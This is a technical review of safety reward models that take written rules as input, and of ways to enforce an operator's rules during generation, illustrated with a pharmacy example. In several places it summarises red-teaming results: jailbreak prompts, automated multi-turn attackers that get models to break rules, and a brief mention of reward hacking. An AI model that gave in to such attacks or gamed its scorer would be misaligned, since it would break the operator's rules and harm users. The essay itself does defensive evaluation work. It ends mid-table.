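Jiang and colleagues designed the Configurable Safety Reward Model (CSRM), presented at ICML 2026, to respond to changes in the specification. A specification for CSRM is a list of categories, each with a guideline that describes what it forbids and allows. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for one pass over about 920,000 examples. The conversations came from existing safety datasets and only the new specifications were synthetic, so they needed no new human labels.

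The first training method changes the list of categories. For each conversation, a reasoning model writes one new category that the response violates and one that it doesn't. A program removes some of the original categories at random and may add either or both of the new ones. The label is "unsafe" if the altered list contains any category that the response violates, and "safe" otherwise. For example, a recipe for beef stew with red wine would get these labels:

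| Categories in the specification | Label |
|---|---|
| Violence, hate speech | safe |
| Violence, hate speech, mentions of alcohol | unsafe |
| Violence, hate speech, weapons | safe |

LlamaGuard's training also removed categories at random, but removing a category can only change a label from unsafe to safe. A classifier trained that way can label everything that looks harmless as safe and never be wrong. That shortcut fails on the second row of the table.

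The second method changes the wording of a single category. A language model lists the kinds of violation within the category and sorts them by severity. It then writes a series of guidelines. The first forbids only the most severe kind, the second forbids the two most severe, and so on, so any two guidelines should be stricter and looser versions of the same rule.

The language model does not always write what the instructions ask for, so Jiang and colleagues test each pair of guidelines. A classifier judges up to 200 responses that violate the category under both guidelines. If it flags $n$ responses under the looser guideline and $k$ of those under the stricter one, $k/n$ estimates how often the stricter guideline catches what the looser one does. They keep the pair only if the lower 95% Clopper–Pearson confidence limit for the true share is above 0.95. When $k=n$, this limit is $0.05^{1/n}$,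 so the pair needs at least 59 flagged responses to pass. If the stricter guideline misses one, the minimum rises to 93, and with 200 flagged responses it can miss at most four.

The test removes pairs that are in the wrong order, but a pair whose guidelines flag exactly the same responses would still pass. Its results also depend on how the classifier interprets the wording. Either weakness could help explain why the researchers disputed the order of some of the retained pairs.

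#### The joint loss

CSRM gives its verdict as a single word, and its score is the log-odds of "safe" against "unsafe":

$$s(x,y,p)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\text{safe}\mid x,y,p)}{\pi_\theta(\text{unsafe}\mid x,y,p)}.$$

Each probability adds up a few spellings of the word, such as "safe" and "Safe". The classification loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct label. The second loss compares the score of one response under the looser and the stricter guideline:

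$$\mathcal L_{\text{rm}}=-\log\sigma\big(s(x,y,p_{\text{loose}})-s(x,y,p_{\text{strict}})-m\big).$$

The two scores appear in the opposite order in the paper, which would train the model to rate responses as safer under stricter rules. This is probably a misprint, because in the paper's tests the correct result is to rate them as less safe.

The second loss has the form of the Bradley–Terry loss, but it compares the same response under two specifications. Any part of the score that depends only on the response therefore cancels. With $m=0$, a scorer that ignores the specification has a gap of zero and a loss of $\log 2\approx0.69$ on every pair, however well it recognises harm. A gap of 3 would reduce the loss to 0.05.

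The margin $m$ sets a minimum gap. In tests on a smaller model, Qwen3-2B, the F1 on CoSApien was 0.890 with a margin of 0 and 0.757 with a margin of 1, so Jiang and colleagues use no margin. They point out that their statistical test confirms the order of two guidelines but not the size of the difference, so a large margin can require a gap that the wording doesn't justify.

### Results on unseen specifications

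The table shows F1 on both tests of unfamiliar rules and CSRM's calibration error on CoSApien. Calibration error measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the observed frequencies.

| | CoSApien F1 | CoSApien calibration error | DynaBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, unmodified | 0.814 | 0.169 | 0.734 |
| CSRM without either method | 0.824 | 0.141 | 0.668 |
| CSRM with strictness pairs only | 0.815 | 0.123 | 0.692 |
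| CSRM | 0.946 | 0.076 | 0.758 |

Safety training without the two methods made Llama worse at DynaBench's unfamiliar rules and hardly changed its F1 on CoSApien. Adding and removing categories accounts for most of the improvement on both tests. The strictness pairs mainly improved the scorer's ability to compare guidelines. With them, it gave a response a lower score under the stricter guideline 76.2% of the time on BeaverTails conversations, up from 58.3%. Jiang and colleagues credit these pairs with most of the improvement in calibration, but the category changes reduced calibration error more on both CoSApien and BeaverTails. The researchers did not test the category changes alone, so the two effects are hard to separate.

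The score of 0.946 on CoSApien is a clear gain over the base model's 0.814, even with only 200 items. The gain on DynaBench, from 0.734 to 0.758, could easily be chance, since it corresponds to roughly a dozen of the 543 conversations.

Differences in test procedure can also change scores by more than this gain. Jiang and colleagues cite the developers' F1 of 0.731 for DynaGuard-8B on DynaBench. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) ran the same model on the same conversations and got 0.773. They also measured 0.813 for GPT-5.2, a general model from OpenAI. Both of their scores are above CSRM's, although nobody has run all three models under the same conditions.

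Models also score higher on unseen rules when those rules resemble the ones they were trained on. Feng and colleagues built a second test from records of AI agents using software tools, with up to 100 rules per specification. DynaGuard-8B, which was trained on conversations, fell to 0.670 on this test. AdaGuard-8B, which was trained on such records, reached 0.887 but scored 0.761 on DynaBench. A pharmacy whose rules differ from those in all of these datasets should expect scores closer to the lower ones.

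### The strict, removed and allowed test

An F1 score does not reveal how much a scorer relies on the specification, because a response can break both the written rules and ordinary norms. Jiang and colleagues separated the two by changing the rules and keeping the responses fixed. They took BeaverTails responses that violate a single category and scored them under three specifications:

| Treatment of the target category | Target responses flagged as unsafe |
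|---|---|
| Strict: the category forbids the content | 0.843 |
| Removed: the category is absent | 0.718 |
| Allowed: a rule expressly permits the content | 0.135 |

Removing the category lowered the unsafe rate by only 0.125, while allowing the content lowered it by 0.708. CSRM therefore responds much more strongly to an express permission than to the absence of a prohibition. The edits shifted the rates for responses that violated other categories by only 0.02 and 0.04.

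In CSRM's training data, a response counted as safe if no category in the specification prohibited it. After a category was removed, a scorer that fully followed the specification should have flagged few of the target responses, but CSRM flagged 72%. Some of these responses may have fallen under another category still in the list, since BeaverTails includes broad ones such as unethical behaviour. Jiang and colleagues attribute the effect to a remaining bias towards common safety norms. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's safety training had already introduced this bias, and most of CSRM's training examples are consistent with those norms.

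An operator should therefore write permissions out in full. If a hospital wants its assistant to discuss lethal doses with toxicologists, deleting the rule against it may change little, and explicitly permitting it would work much better.

An editor who adds a permission to the specification should also delete the old prohibition, because the outcome depends on the topic if both remain. In a related experiment on 599 responses, CSRM flagged 91% when the specification forbade the content, 2% when it allowed the content and 27% when it contained both clauses. The last figure varied widely by topic; for example, it was 9% for privacy violations and 83% for financial crime.

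#### Running the test on another scorer

The same test works on any scorer that accepts a written specification. The operator collects about 100 responses that break only the target rule, plus 100 that break only other rules. The operator also writes three versions of the specification that differ only in the target rule, which is strict in the first, removed in the second and replaced by a permission in the third. The scorer then scores each response under each version.

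A scorer that ignores the specification flags the same share of responses under every version of it. The difference between the flag rates under the strict version and the version that allows the behavior measures how strongly the wording affects the verdicts. The flag rate with the rule removed shows what the scorer does by default. Verdicts on responses that break other rules should stay the same across all versions. With 100 responses, each rate has a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points.

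The pharmacy also needs a version of the test that Jiang and colleagues did not run. Their target responses were harmful by ordinary standards, so the test measured whether a permission could override the scorer's norms. The pharmacy forbids things most people consider harmless, such as recommending a branded painkiller. For that rule, the removed and allowed rates will probably both be near zero, so the strict rate matters most. A strict rate of only 40% would mean that the scorer misses most violations.

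### Scorers that reason before they judge

Other models also accept written rules, but most generate some reasoning before the verdict. The table compares five, and the F1 scores are from Jiang and colleagues unless noted.

| Scorer | Input besides the prompt | Output | Reasoning | Results on unseen rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSRM, 8B | Specification, one response | Log-odds of "safe" | None | F1 0.946 on CoSApien, 0.758 on DynaBench |
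| DynaGuard-8B | Rules, whole conversation | PASS or FAIL | Optional | F1 0.782 on CoSApien, 0.731 on DynaBench (0.773 in the later run) |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | Specification, text to judge | Verdict | Always | F1 0.859 on CoSApien, 0.664 on DynaBench |
| RewardAnything-8B | Principle, list of responses | Scores from 1 to 5 and a ranking | Normally | 81.9% of pairs under 50 new principles |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B | Responses, optional principles | Scores from 1 to 10 | Always | General reward benchmarks only: 69.9% |

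The last two results measure accuracy on preference pairs, so they are not comparable with the F1 scores.

In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a scorer to follow principles such as "Favor responses using clear, concise language". They wrote 200 principles on content, structure, tone, logic and style, and used 150 for training and 50 for testing. The scorer started as Qwen3-8B, which ranked 71.3% of the test pairs correctly. Reinforcement learning raised this to 81.9%, while supervised training on the same data lowered it to 62.3%.

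A model can reach much of that accuracy without seeing the principle. A version that Yu and colleagues trained and tested without principles ranked 67.4% of pairs correctly, probably because good responses tend to be better under many principles. The principles are mostly about quality and style, so the result is little evidence of how well a model would apply a rule on other customers' prescriptions. Four large language models supplied the correct rankings by consensus, and human annotators accepted or rejected each one.

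By default, DeepSeek-GRM writes its own principles for each prompt, criticises the responses against them and extracts scores from the criticism. An operator who wants its own rules applied has to supply them instead. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested supplied principles on Gemma-2-27B before training it to become DeepSeek-GRM. Its accuracy on a set of difficult chat comparisons rose from 59.1% without principles to 68.0% with them. But they had kept only principles that led GPT-4o to the right answer, so the gain is larger than an operator should expect from rules written in advance.

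OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two open-weight models, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, that reason about a developer's policy and then classify a message. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*, the larger model scored 46.3% on OpenAI's internal test with multiple policies, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5. It also reports OpenAI's warning that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples still do better on complex tasks. An operator with stable rules and plenty of labels may therefore prefer to train its own scorer.

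#### What reasoning adds

The evidence on whether reasoning is worth the extra computation is mixed. RewardAnything's accuracy fell from 81.9% to 73.9% without reasoning. *DynaGuard* reports a much smaller drop for DynaGuard-8B on DynaBench, from 73.1% to 72.5%. Training may explain the difference, since a third of DynaGuard's supervised examples included reasoning and the rest gave the label directly. CSRM, which doesn't use reasoning, had a higher F1 than gpt-oss-safeguard-20B on both tests of unfamiliar rules.

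Exposure to varied rules seems to matter more than training with reasoning. *DynaGuard* reports that Qwen3-4B scored 26.7% on DynaBench before training and 33.3% after training on ordinary safety data with reasoning. Training on 40,000 DynaBench examples with labels alone raised the score to 75.9%, and adding reasoning and reinforcement learning gave 75.4%. The test rules were new to the model, but they came from the same project as the training rules.

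Operators can also use the reasoning to see which rule the scorer applied. If gpt-oss-safeguard rejects a leaflet quotation and its reasoning mentions the rule against dose recommendations, the pharmacy can clarify that rule. However, the reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its verdict, even if it sounds plausible, so the pharmacy still needs to test the edited rule.

### From training reward to decoding score

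Jiang and colleagues tested CSRM as a training reward by fine-tuning Mistral-7B-Instruct separately for each CoSApien specification, with two training algorithms. The reward was CSRM's safety score multiplied by a helpfulness score. These models had the best combined safety and helpfulness in all ten comparisons with models trained on LlamaGuard's or Llama's scores. But with reinforcement learning, the models trained on Llama's scores were safer in all five settings. For the Arab book publisher, the model trained with CSRM scored 0.766 for safety and 4.75 out of 5 for helpfulness, and the one trained with Llama scored 0.916 and 3.80.

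This procedure avoids a new reward model for each specification but still retrains the generating model each time. Yu and colleagues also trained a model using RewardAnything and a single written principle about refusals. Neither experiment shows what happens when the scorer steers a frozen model.

One of Jiang and colleagues' two algorithms comes close to using CSRM in decoding. For each prompt, it samples 100 responses, ranks them by the product of safety and helpfulness, and pairs some of the top five with some of the bottom five for training. The top response is the one best-of-100 would return. Comparing these responses under the written rules would have tested CSRM in decoding, but the paper evaluates only the fine-tuned models.

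*DynaGuard* includes a test with a frozen generator. Ministral-8B answered prompts from IFEval, a benchmark of precise instructions, and DynaGuard checked each answer against the instructions. When DynaGuard found a violation, it wrote an explanation, and Ministral tried again with that explanation in its prompt. Accuracy rose from 57.3% to 63.8%, while three other safety classifiers brought no improvement. This is encouraging for rules that DynaGuard was not trained on, but the experiment did not test whether its scores could select the best of several answers.

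#### Which decoders can use the score

Once the operator fixes $p$, $r(x,y,p)$ is an ordinary score for a prompt and response, so any decoder that scores complete responses can use it. Best-of-N is the simplest choice. *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation* (2026) describes another decoder that needs only samples from the base model and a score for each complete response. Its experiments use fixed reward functions, but the method would work unchanged with a specification-conditioned one.

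Controlled decoding is a poor fit because each new specification would need a new value function. When *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) switched to a different reward model, it had to score the data again and retrain the value function. Even then, controlled decoding improved results negligibly with one reward model and worsened them with the other. A value function that also read the specification might avoid the retraining, but it would need training on many specifications, as CSRM did.

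CSRM's strictness pairs compare one response under two specifications, but a decoder has to compare different responses under the same specification. The paper's most relevant test uses pairs of SafeRLHF responses in which one is safer. CSRM ranked 76.3% of these pairs correctly and the unmodified Llama ranked 64.2%, though CSRM was probably helped by having trained on data from the same source. On CoSApien, the area under the precision–recall curve was 0.987 for CSRM and 0.973 for Llama, so Llama ranked the responses almost as well and mainly lacked a good cut-off. The pharmacy could therefore try an ordinary chat model with its rules in the prompt before installing a special scorer.

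### Counting the calls

A decoder that scores ten candidates at each of 200 tokens needs 2,000 scorings per response, while best-of-16 needs only 16. The specification and the reasoning both add tokens to every scoring. The table assumes a specification of 1,500 tokens, a prompt of 100 tokens and 300 tokens of reasoning per scoring. The middle row uses the rate at which CARDS called its reward model on llama-7b.

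| Decoding rule | Scorings | Input tokens to the scorer | Reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 16 | 28,800 | 4,800 |
| CARDS | about 60 | about 100,000 | 18,000 |
| Ten candidates at every token | 2,000 | about 3.4 million | 600,000 |

Putting the specification before the response in the scorer's input lets the server process the specification and prompt once and reuse the intermediate results for every candidate. For best-of-16, this reduces the input processed from 28,800 tokens to 4,800. But it doesn't shorten the reasoning, which is already longer than the 16 candidates' combined 3,200 tokens. Scoring every token with a reasoning model is clearly impractical. TechInformed reports that computing cost and delay can limit the constant use of gpt-oss-safeguard even as an ordinary filter.

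RewardAnything can score a whole list of responses in one call, so best-of-16 might need only one passage of reasoning. DeepSeek-GRM can also take several responses at once, but it is more accurate when it judges them repeatedly and the scores are summed. Liu and colleagues raised its average accuracy from 67.9% with one sampled judgement to 70.6% with eight, but only to 71.0% with 32.

### Unfinished text, long specifications and extreme scores

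Specification-conditioned scorers, like other reward models, have difficulty scoring unfinished text. *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (2025) notes that a reward model may give a good partial response a lower score just because it stops in the middle of a word, and therefore scores text at longer intervals.

Whether a scorer can judge an unfinished response also depends on the type of rule. If the pharmacy forbids any mention of another customer's prescription, a sentence that contains one is already a violation, and nothing the assistant writes afterwards can repair it. But if every answer about side effects must include the pharmacy's phone number, any answer may look non-compliant until its last line. The film studio's rule about fraud is similar because the punishment may come at the end. An operator could give the scorer only the first kind of rule while the response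 is unfinished, then apply the full specification at the end. This requires no retraining, but the operator would have to test it.

#### Specifications that do not fit

Some DynaBench specifications are too long for CSRM, so Jiang and colleagues used BM25 to pick the 20 most relevant rules for each conversation. BM25 is a search method that here ranks rules by the words they share with the conversation, giving rare words more weight. The ten highest-ranked rules already included the violated ones in more than 90% of cases. When the search misses the violated rule, CSRM has no text from which to recognise the violation.

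If retrieval during decoding uses the response as well as the prompt, two candidates may get different sets of rules, and their scores would not be comparable. The operator should combine the rules retrieved for all candidates and score each candidate under the combined list.

A long specification also gives a scorer more chances to make errors. If a scorer wrongly flags a compliant response under each rule 1% of the time, and the errors are independent, it will reject about 39% of compliant responses under 50 rules. Judging one rule at a time may reduce such errors, and *DynaGuard* labeled its training data this way because general language models are best at judging single rules. With 50 rules, though, best-of-16 would need 800 scorings. Long lists are not always harder for a trained scorer. AdaGuard-8B was still 88.4% accurate on specifications with 51 to 100 rules, although Feng and colleagues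 caution that the length groups also differ in content.

#### Scores that are too close or too far apart

Jiang and colleagues argue that safety classifiers often return probabilities near 0 or 1, and that reasoning models can return probabilities that are too similar. Both kinds of scores are poor rewards for reinforcement learning. When best-of-N uses a safety score alone, only the ranking of the responses matters, so either kind of score works as long as the ranking is correct and there are no ties.

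The size of the gap between safety scores matters once the decoder also uses helpfulness scores. Suppose it multiplies each response's safety and helpfulness scores, as Jiang and colleagues do in training, and a dose recommendation has a helpfulness of 5 and a leaflet quotation 4. If the scorer gives them safety probabilities of 0.45 and 0.55, the products are 2.25 and 2.20, so the decoder picks the recommendation even though the scorer correctly rated the quotation safer. With probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95, the products are 0.25 and 3.80, so the decoder picks the quotation.

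Log-odds have the opposite weakness. Two responses with safety probabilities of 0.999 and 0.9999 are both almost certainly compliant, but their log-odds are 6.9 and 9.2. If the decoder adds log-odds to helpfulness with equal weight, the second response gains 2.3 points for a difference that hardly matters. An operator can avoid this by capping the log-odds or by choosing the most helpful response among those above a safety threshold.

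Any score threshold needs checking for each specification. CSRM's calibration error was 0.017 on BeaverTails, which it had trained on, and 0.076 on CoSApien, so a score of 0.9 may not correspond to the same violation rate under new rules. Whole-number scores also produce ties. With 16 candidates and five possible scores, at least four candidates must have the same score. Adding up repeated judgements, as DeepSeek-GRM does, breaks many ties but requires more model calls.

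Jiang and colleagues also have not measured how far a decoder can raise these scores before quality falls. They state that they did not specifically study reward hacking, in which a model obtains high scores in ways that the rules' writers did not intend. For instance, a response might follow the exact wording of the pharmacy's rules while still implying a dose. As with any learned scorer, the operator still has to test different numbers of samples for each new specification.

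The final check should use responses from the operator's own model. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) found that, when selecting captions for images, higher accuracy on preference pairs does not necessarily lead to better best-of-N selection. The pharmacy could sample 16 responses to each of 200 prompts and have two pharmacists each judge the response the scorer selects and a randomly chosen one, without telling them which is which. This would directly test whether the scorer reduces violations of the new rules. At a minute per judgement, it would take about 13 hours in total.

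## Giving the specification to the generating model instead

If a reward model can take the pharmacy's rules as input, so can the language model that writes the answers. The pharmacy can put its rules in the system prompt, which contains the operator's instructions at the start of every conversation. It then doesn't need to train a reward model, and it can edit the prompt when the rules change.

Putting the specification in the generating model's prompt works well for direct requests. For *Pluralistic Behavior Suite* (2025), Varshney, Sreedhar and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 300 specifications for companies in 30 industries, then asked six models for things the rules forbid. Adding the specification to the prompt cut the share of responses that clearly broke the rules from 9.6% to 0.2% for GPT-4o and from 12.7% to 3.9% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A general content-moderation model flagged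 at most 0.4% of any model's responses, so it would have caught few of these violations.

However, a prompt's effect depends on how well the model follows it. In the DeAL experiments, a model given a safety prompt still gave harmful answers to 37% of malicious questions. Researchers have tried to make written rules more effective through extra training, reasoning, self-criticism and changes to token probabilities.

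### Training a model once for many specifications

Controllable Safety Alignment (CoSA; Zhang et al., October 2024) fine-tunes a language model once so that it follows whatever safety rules its system prompt contains. The training method, CoSAlign, pairs each prompt with four specifications: one that allows none of the prompt's risks, one that allows only some, one that allows all, and one that overlaps with them only partly or not at all. This variety pushes the model to use the specification's text, much as adding and removing categories did for CSRM.

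A program writes each specification by inserting the permitted categories into one of ten templates. CoSAlign first fine-tunes the model on the preferred responses, then applies direct preference optimisation (DPO) to pairs of better and worse responses.

The evaluation combines safety and helpfulness. For response $j$, a judge gives a helpfulness score $h_j$ between 0 and 1 and a compliance score $f_j$, which is 1 if the response obeys the specification and −1 if it does not. The CoSA-Score is the average product over $n$ responses:

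$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}h_jf_j.$$

If the pharmacy's assistant quotes a leaflet in compliance with the specification (helpfulness 0.8), refuses a second request (helpfulness 0) and recommends a dose when this is forbidden (helpfulness 0.9), its score is $(0.8+0-0.9)/3\approx-0.03$. It would score 0 by refusing everything. Each violation cancels one equally helpful compliant answer, which may be far too lenient for a pharmacy.

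Zhang and colleagues kept weapons, drugs and sexual content out of the training data and used them for the unseen specifications. GPT-4o judged the responses of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Method | CoSA-Score | Helpful and compliant | Helpful but violating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification in the prompt | 0.091 | 14.7% | 2.9% |
| Specification and five examples | 0.141 | 20.2% | 3.0% |
| CoSAlign | 0.293 | 42.8% | 8.0% |
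| CoSAlign, filtering its own answers | 0.274 | 36.6% | 4.0% |
| CoSAlign, filtered by GPT-4o | 0.364 | 42.8% | 0% |

Training tripled the score, mainly because the model gave more helpful answers to requests that the specification allowed. But the trained model also produced more violations than the untrained one. The test was fairly easy, since only the topics were new and the specifications were still lists of permitted categories written from templates.

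CoSApien's hand-written specifications are a better test of new rules. Human judges gave the CoSAlign model a score of 0.597, with 77% of its responses helpful and compliant and 8% helpful but violating. Another Llama model, which had only the specification and five examples in its prompt, scored 0.580 after human annotators removed every violation. With 200 prompts, the two scores are practically equal, but 16 of the CoSAlign model's responses were helpful but violating, so an operator with strict rules would prefer the filtered model.

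CoSA requires one training run for each generating model instead of a scorer for each specification, so an operator that can't train its model can't use it. Training lowered Llama's average on four general benchmarks slightly, from 75.2 to 74.3. Zhang and colleagues could run only the first stage of training on GPT-4o, which raised its score on unseen specifications from 0.212 to 0.288 but also raised violations from 1.8% to 16.5%.

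A model that follows any specification will also follow a dangerous one, so Zhang and colleagues propose that the model's provider review each specification and that end users never have access to the system prompt.

### Reasoning about the rules before answering

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, ICML 2026) presents ALIGN3, a 2025 method that inserts the specification into this text in three stages. It starts with behavioural rules, which cover content, format and helpfulness. When the model is about to stop reasoning, ALIGN3 adds the safety rules and an instruction to revise the plan. Finally, it has the model check the plan against all the rules. The pharmacy's assistant might first plan a full answer about ibuprofen, then replace the dose recommendation with a quotation from the leaflet, and finally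 add the missing phone number.

The same paper introduces SpecBench, which has 1,500 prompts and 103 rules across five scenarios, including health education and children's stories. Two-thirds of the prompts are designed to elicit a violation, and the researchers disguised these with tactics from real attempts to get round chatbots' safeguards. A response that breaks any safety rule scores 0. Any other response scores $0.3+0.7b$, where $b$ is the share of relevant behavioural rules it meets. A safe response that meets eight of ten such rules scores 0.86. The specification alignment rate (SAR) is the average score over all prompts.

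GPT-4.1 judged the results for Qwen3-14B:

| Method | Broke no safety rule | SAR | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 64.3% | 51.0% | 946 |
| No reasoning, best-of-15 | 64.2% | 53.2% | 14,231 |
| Ordinary reasoning | 70.0% | 57.3% | 1,550 |
| Longer reasoning | 70.1% | 57.3% | 1,837 |
| ALIGN3 | 76.4% | 62.9% | 1,832 |

Longer reasoning used as many tokens as ALIGN3 but did no better than ordinary reasoning. ALIGN3's gain therefore seems to come from bringing the rules back at the right points. Swapping the first two stages lowered the SAR by only 0.4 points, but moving the final check to the start lowered it by more than 2.

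The best-of-15 result is weak evidence against external scorers. The experiment used a general reward model, which improved the behavioural scores but not safety. A scorer trained on the specifications or able to read them might have done much better. The researchers also did not combine best-of-15 with reasoning.

Even with ALIGN3, almost a quarter of Qwen3-14B's responses broke a safety rule. The SAR of a weaker reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, rose from 35.0% to 42.8%, still below that of Qwen3-14B without reasoning. Extra steps can also lower SAR. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct repeatedly criticised and revised its answers, its SAR fell from 44.5% to 35.2%.

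A better generating model made a larger difference. With the specification in the prompt and no special method, GPT-5.4 reached a SAR of 85.3%, Kimi K2.5 74.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 72.1%. GPT-5.4 still broke a safety rule in 3.2% of its responses, or about 48 of 1,500. ALIGN3 might reduce such failures, but it has to insert text into the model's reasoning, and operators that rent a model usually can't do that.

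### Rewriting the instructions for self-criticism

In self-criticism, a model writes an answer, criticises it against a written principle and revises it. *MetaSC* (Gallego, 2025) adds a fourth step, in which a second model, the meta-critic, reads the whole exchange and rewrites the principle for the next prompt. Both models' weights stay fixed.

No reward guides the rewriting. The meta-critic's instructions always state that the last critique was insufficient, even if it was adequate, and ask for a better principle in one sentence. In one run, the first prompt changed the principle from "Safety and harmless" to a sentence about promoting positive dialogue, protecting people from harm and discouraging illegal activities, and later changes were small.

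Gallego tested MetaSC on 52 jailbreak attacks, with GPT-4o-mini as the meta-critic and Llama Guard 3 judging whether each response was safe. Mistral-7B's responses were safe 4% of the time with a safety prompt, 35% with fixed self-criticism and 88% with MetaSC. For the much larger Hermes-3-405B, the figures were 81%, 97% and 100%. The test did not measure whether MetaSC made the models refuse harmless requests. On 80 prompts from eight broader safety tasks, fixed self-criticism averaged 4.26 out of 5 and MetaSC averaged 4.46, as rated by a different judge, Prometheus.

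Since the largest change came in the first rewrite, a carefully written fixed principle might bring much of the benefit. MetaSC could also damage a detailed specification, because its meta-critic looks for universal principles and avoids specifics. The pharmacy's rules depend on specifics, such as the difference between quoting a dose and recommending one. The pharmacy should keep its rules in a fixed passage and let the meta-critic change only the instructions for checking them.

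Self-criticism requires the model to generate an answer, a critique and a revision. While the principle is still changing, it also requires a call to the meta-critic. The loop needs no external scorer, but the operator needs a separate judge to find out whether the new principle works. Gallego leaves it to future work to include an external reward model in the loop.

### Amplifying the effect of a written principle

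On-the-fly Preference Alignment via Principle-Guided Decoding (OPAD) runs the generating model twice for each token, once with a written principle $c$ in the prompt and once without it. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On-the-fly Preference Alignment via Principle-Guided Decoding*, use the log-ratio of the two probabilities as a reward. Their formula adds the ratio for the previous token, but as written this is the same for every candidate and cancels. The next-token rule is then

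$$p(v)\;\propto\;\pi(v\mid x,c,y_{<t})\left(\frac{\pi(v\mid x,c,y_{<t})}{\pi(v\mid x,y_{<t})}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Suppose the pharmacy's rules change the probabilities of its three tokens as follows:

| Token | Without the rules | With the rules | OPAD, $\beta=1$ | OPAD, $\beta=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "take" | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| "ask" | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| "read" | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

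OPAD amplifies the effect that the rules already have on the model's token probabilities. If the rules have no effect, the ratio is 1 for every token and OPAD changes nothing. If the model misinterprets the rules and becomes less likely to quote the leaflet, OPAD lowers that likelihood further.

GPT-4 Turbo compared OPAD's responses with those of Mistral-7B-Instruct given the same principle in its prompt. On 400 prompts from HH-RLHF, OPAD won 38.3% of the comparisons and lost 22.3%, and the rest were ties. Against best-of-16 with a reward model trained on similar data, OPAD won 30.0% and lost 26.3%. With Vicuna-7B as the base model, it won 25.3% against best-of-16 and lost 36.3%.

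The strength of the guidance, set by $\beta$, needs careful tuning here too. On prompts that asked for a particular role or style, OPAD won 55.5% of comparisons and lost 7.3% with $\beta=2$, but won 39.0% and lost 48.8% with $\beta=0.5$. Zhu and colleagues warn that strict adherence can make the output rigid and formulaic.

The second run doubles the time per token, and the decoder needs the model's next-token probabilities. The benefit appears smaller for models that already follow instructions well. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HH-RLHF, OPAD won 19.5% of comparisons with plain prompting and lost 16.5%. The principles in these tests were short descriptions of helpfulness, harmlessness or a role, so the results provide little evidence about how well OPAD would work with a page of safety rules.

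### Where written rules still fail

Newer models rarely break a single rule on a direct request, but many real requests involve several rules. *Beyond Single-Policy* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,000 labelled cases from deployed chatbots. Of these, 47.6% involved more than one rule, and those cases were about three times as likely to contain an error.

The COPAL test has 900 requests to 30 simulated companies, with each company's complete rules in the system prompt. For example, a pharmacy customer might ask when the shop closes and whether a neighbour has collected her tablets. The assistant has to answer the first part and withhold the second, so both a disclosure and a complete refusal count as errors. Five models made errors on 2.4% to 4.2% of the questions when such requests were split into questions about one rule each. On the combined requests, the error rates of all nine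 models ranged from 15.9% for GPT-5.5 to 49.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 27.0%.

COPAL looks for difficult combinations, so these error rates don't represent normal traffic. Multi-rule requests written without its search method produced errors only 4.0% of the time. GPT-5.5 also wrote the test requests, which may have helped it. The automatic judge missed 30% of the errors that people found, so the true rates on this test are probably higher.

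Models had the most trouble with requirements to do one thing before another. For example, if a pharmacy allows staff to discuss a prescription only after checking the customer's identity, a model may mention the medicine and then ask for the date of birth. COPAL found errors in 55.2% of responses to requests designed to provoke this kind of mistake.

Persistent attackers are another problem. Varshney and colleagues gave an automated attacker up to five attempts, of up to seven turns each, to make the model break each rule. GPT-4o broke 25.1% of the rules and Qwen3-8B broke 84.4%, although both broke fewer than 2% when a few harmless questions preceded one forbidden request. Human annotators agreed only moderately with the judge, and newer models may resist better. *COMPASS* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that seven models handled over 95% of legitimate requests correctly but refused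 only 13% to 40% of adversarial requests for forbidden content.

A rule may also depend on facts that the model doesn't have. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested AI agents on 300 risky cases while withholding the facts needed to apply the organisation's rules. Adding the rules to the prompt reduced violations from 95.3% to 40.7%. Neither the pharmacy's assistant nor a scorer can tell from the conversation alone whether a caller is a patient's parent, so the pharmacy would need a program that checks its records.

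### Whether an external scorer is still needed

Relying on the generating model makes the most sense when rules change often, because the operator can edit the specification as text instead of training a reward model and tuning how strongly it affects decoding. The text can also explain exceptions in full. With a capable model, a prompt is often enough for simple requests, and any improvement in the model's ability to follow instructions helps with every specification.

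A model that misunderstands a rule is likely to misjudge its own answers in the same way. In CoSA, when the trained model filtered its own answers, violations fell from 8.0% to 4.0%, but it also rejected about one in seven of its helpful, compliant answers. When GPT-4o did the filtering instead, it removed every violation and rejected none of the helpful, compliant answers. This was an ideal case, because GPT-4o was also the judge, but it shows how much an accurate separate check could add.

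A separate model given the same rules can be inaccurate too. COPAL gave Gemini 3 Flash each company's full rules and asked it to find errors in 200 responses that people had labelled. It found 26.1% of the errors. When it received a short list of what the answer to each request should include and avoid, it found 69.6%, and over 95% of the responses it flagged were actually wrong. The pharmacy could write such lists for its most common difficult requests, but not for every question.

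### Choosing a prompt, a scorer or both

The pharmacy should first test its model with the rules in the prompt. The test needs direct questions, requests that combine several rules, long conversations with a persistent attacker, and allowed questions that resemble forbidden ones. The results suggest which method to use:

| Method | When to use it |
|---|---|
| Prompt alone | Violations and needless refusals are within the agreed limits on all the tests |
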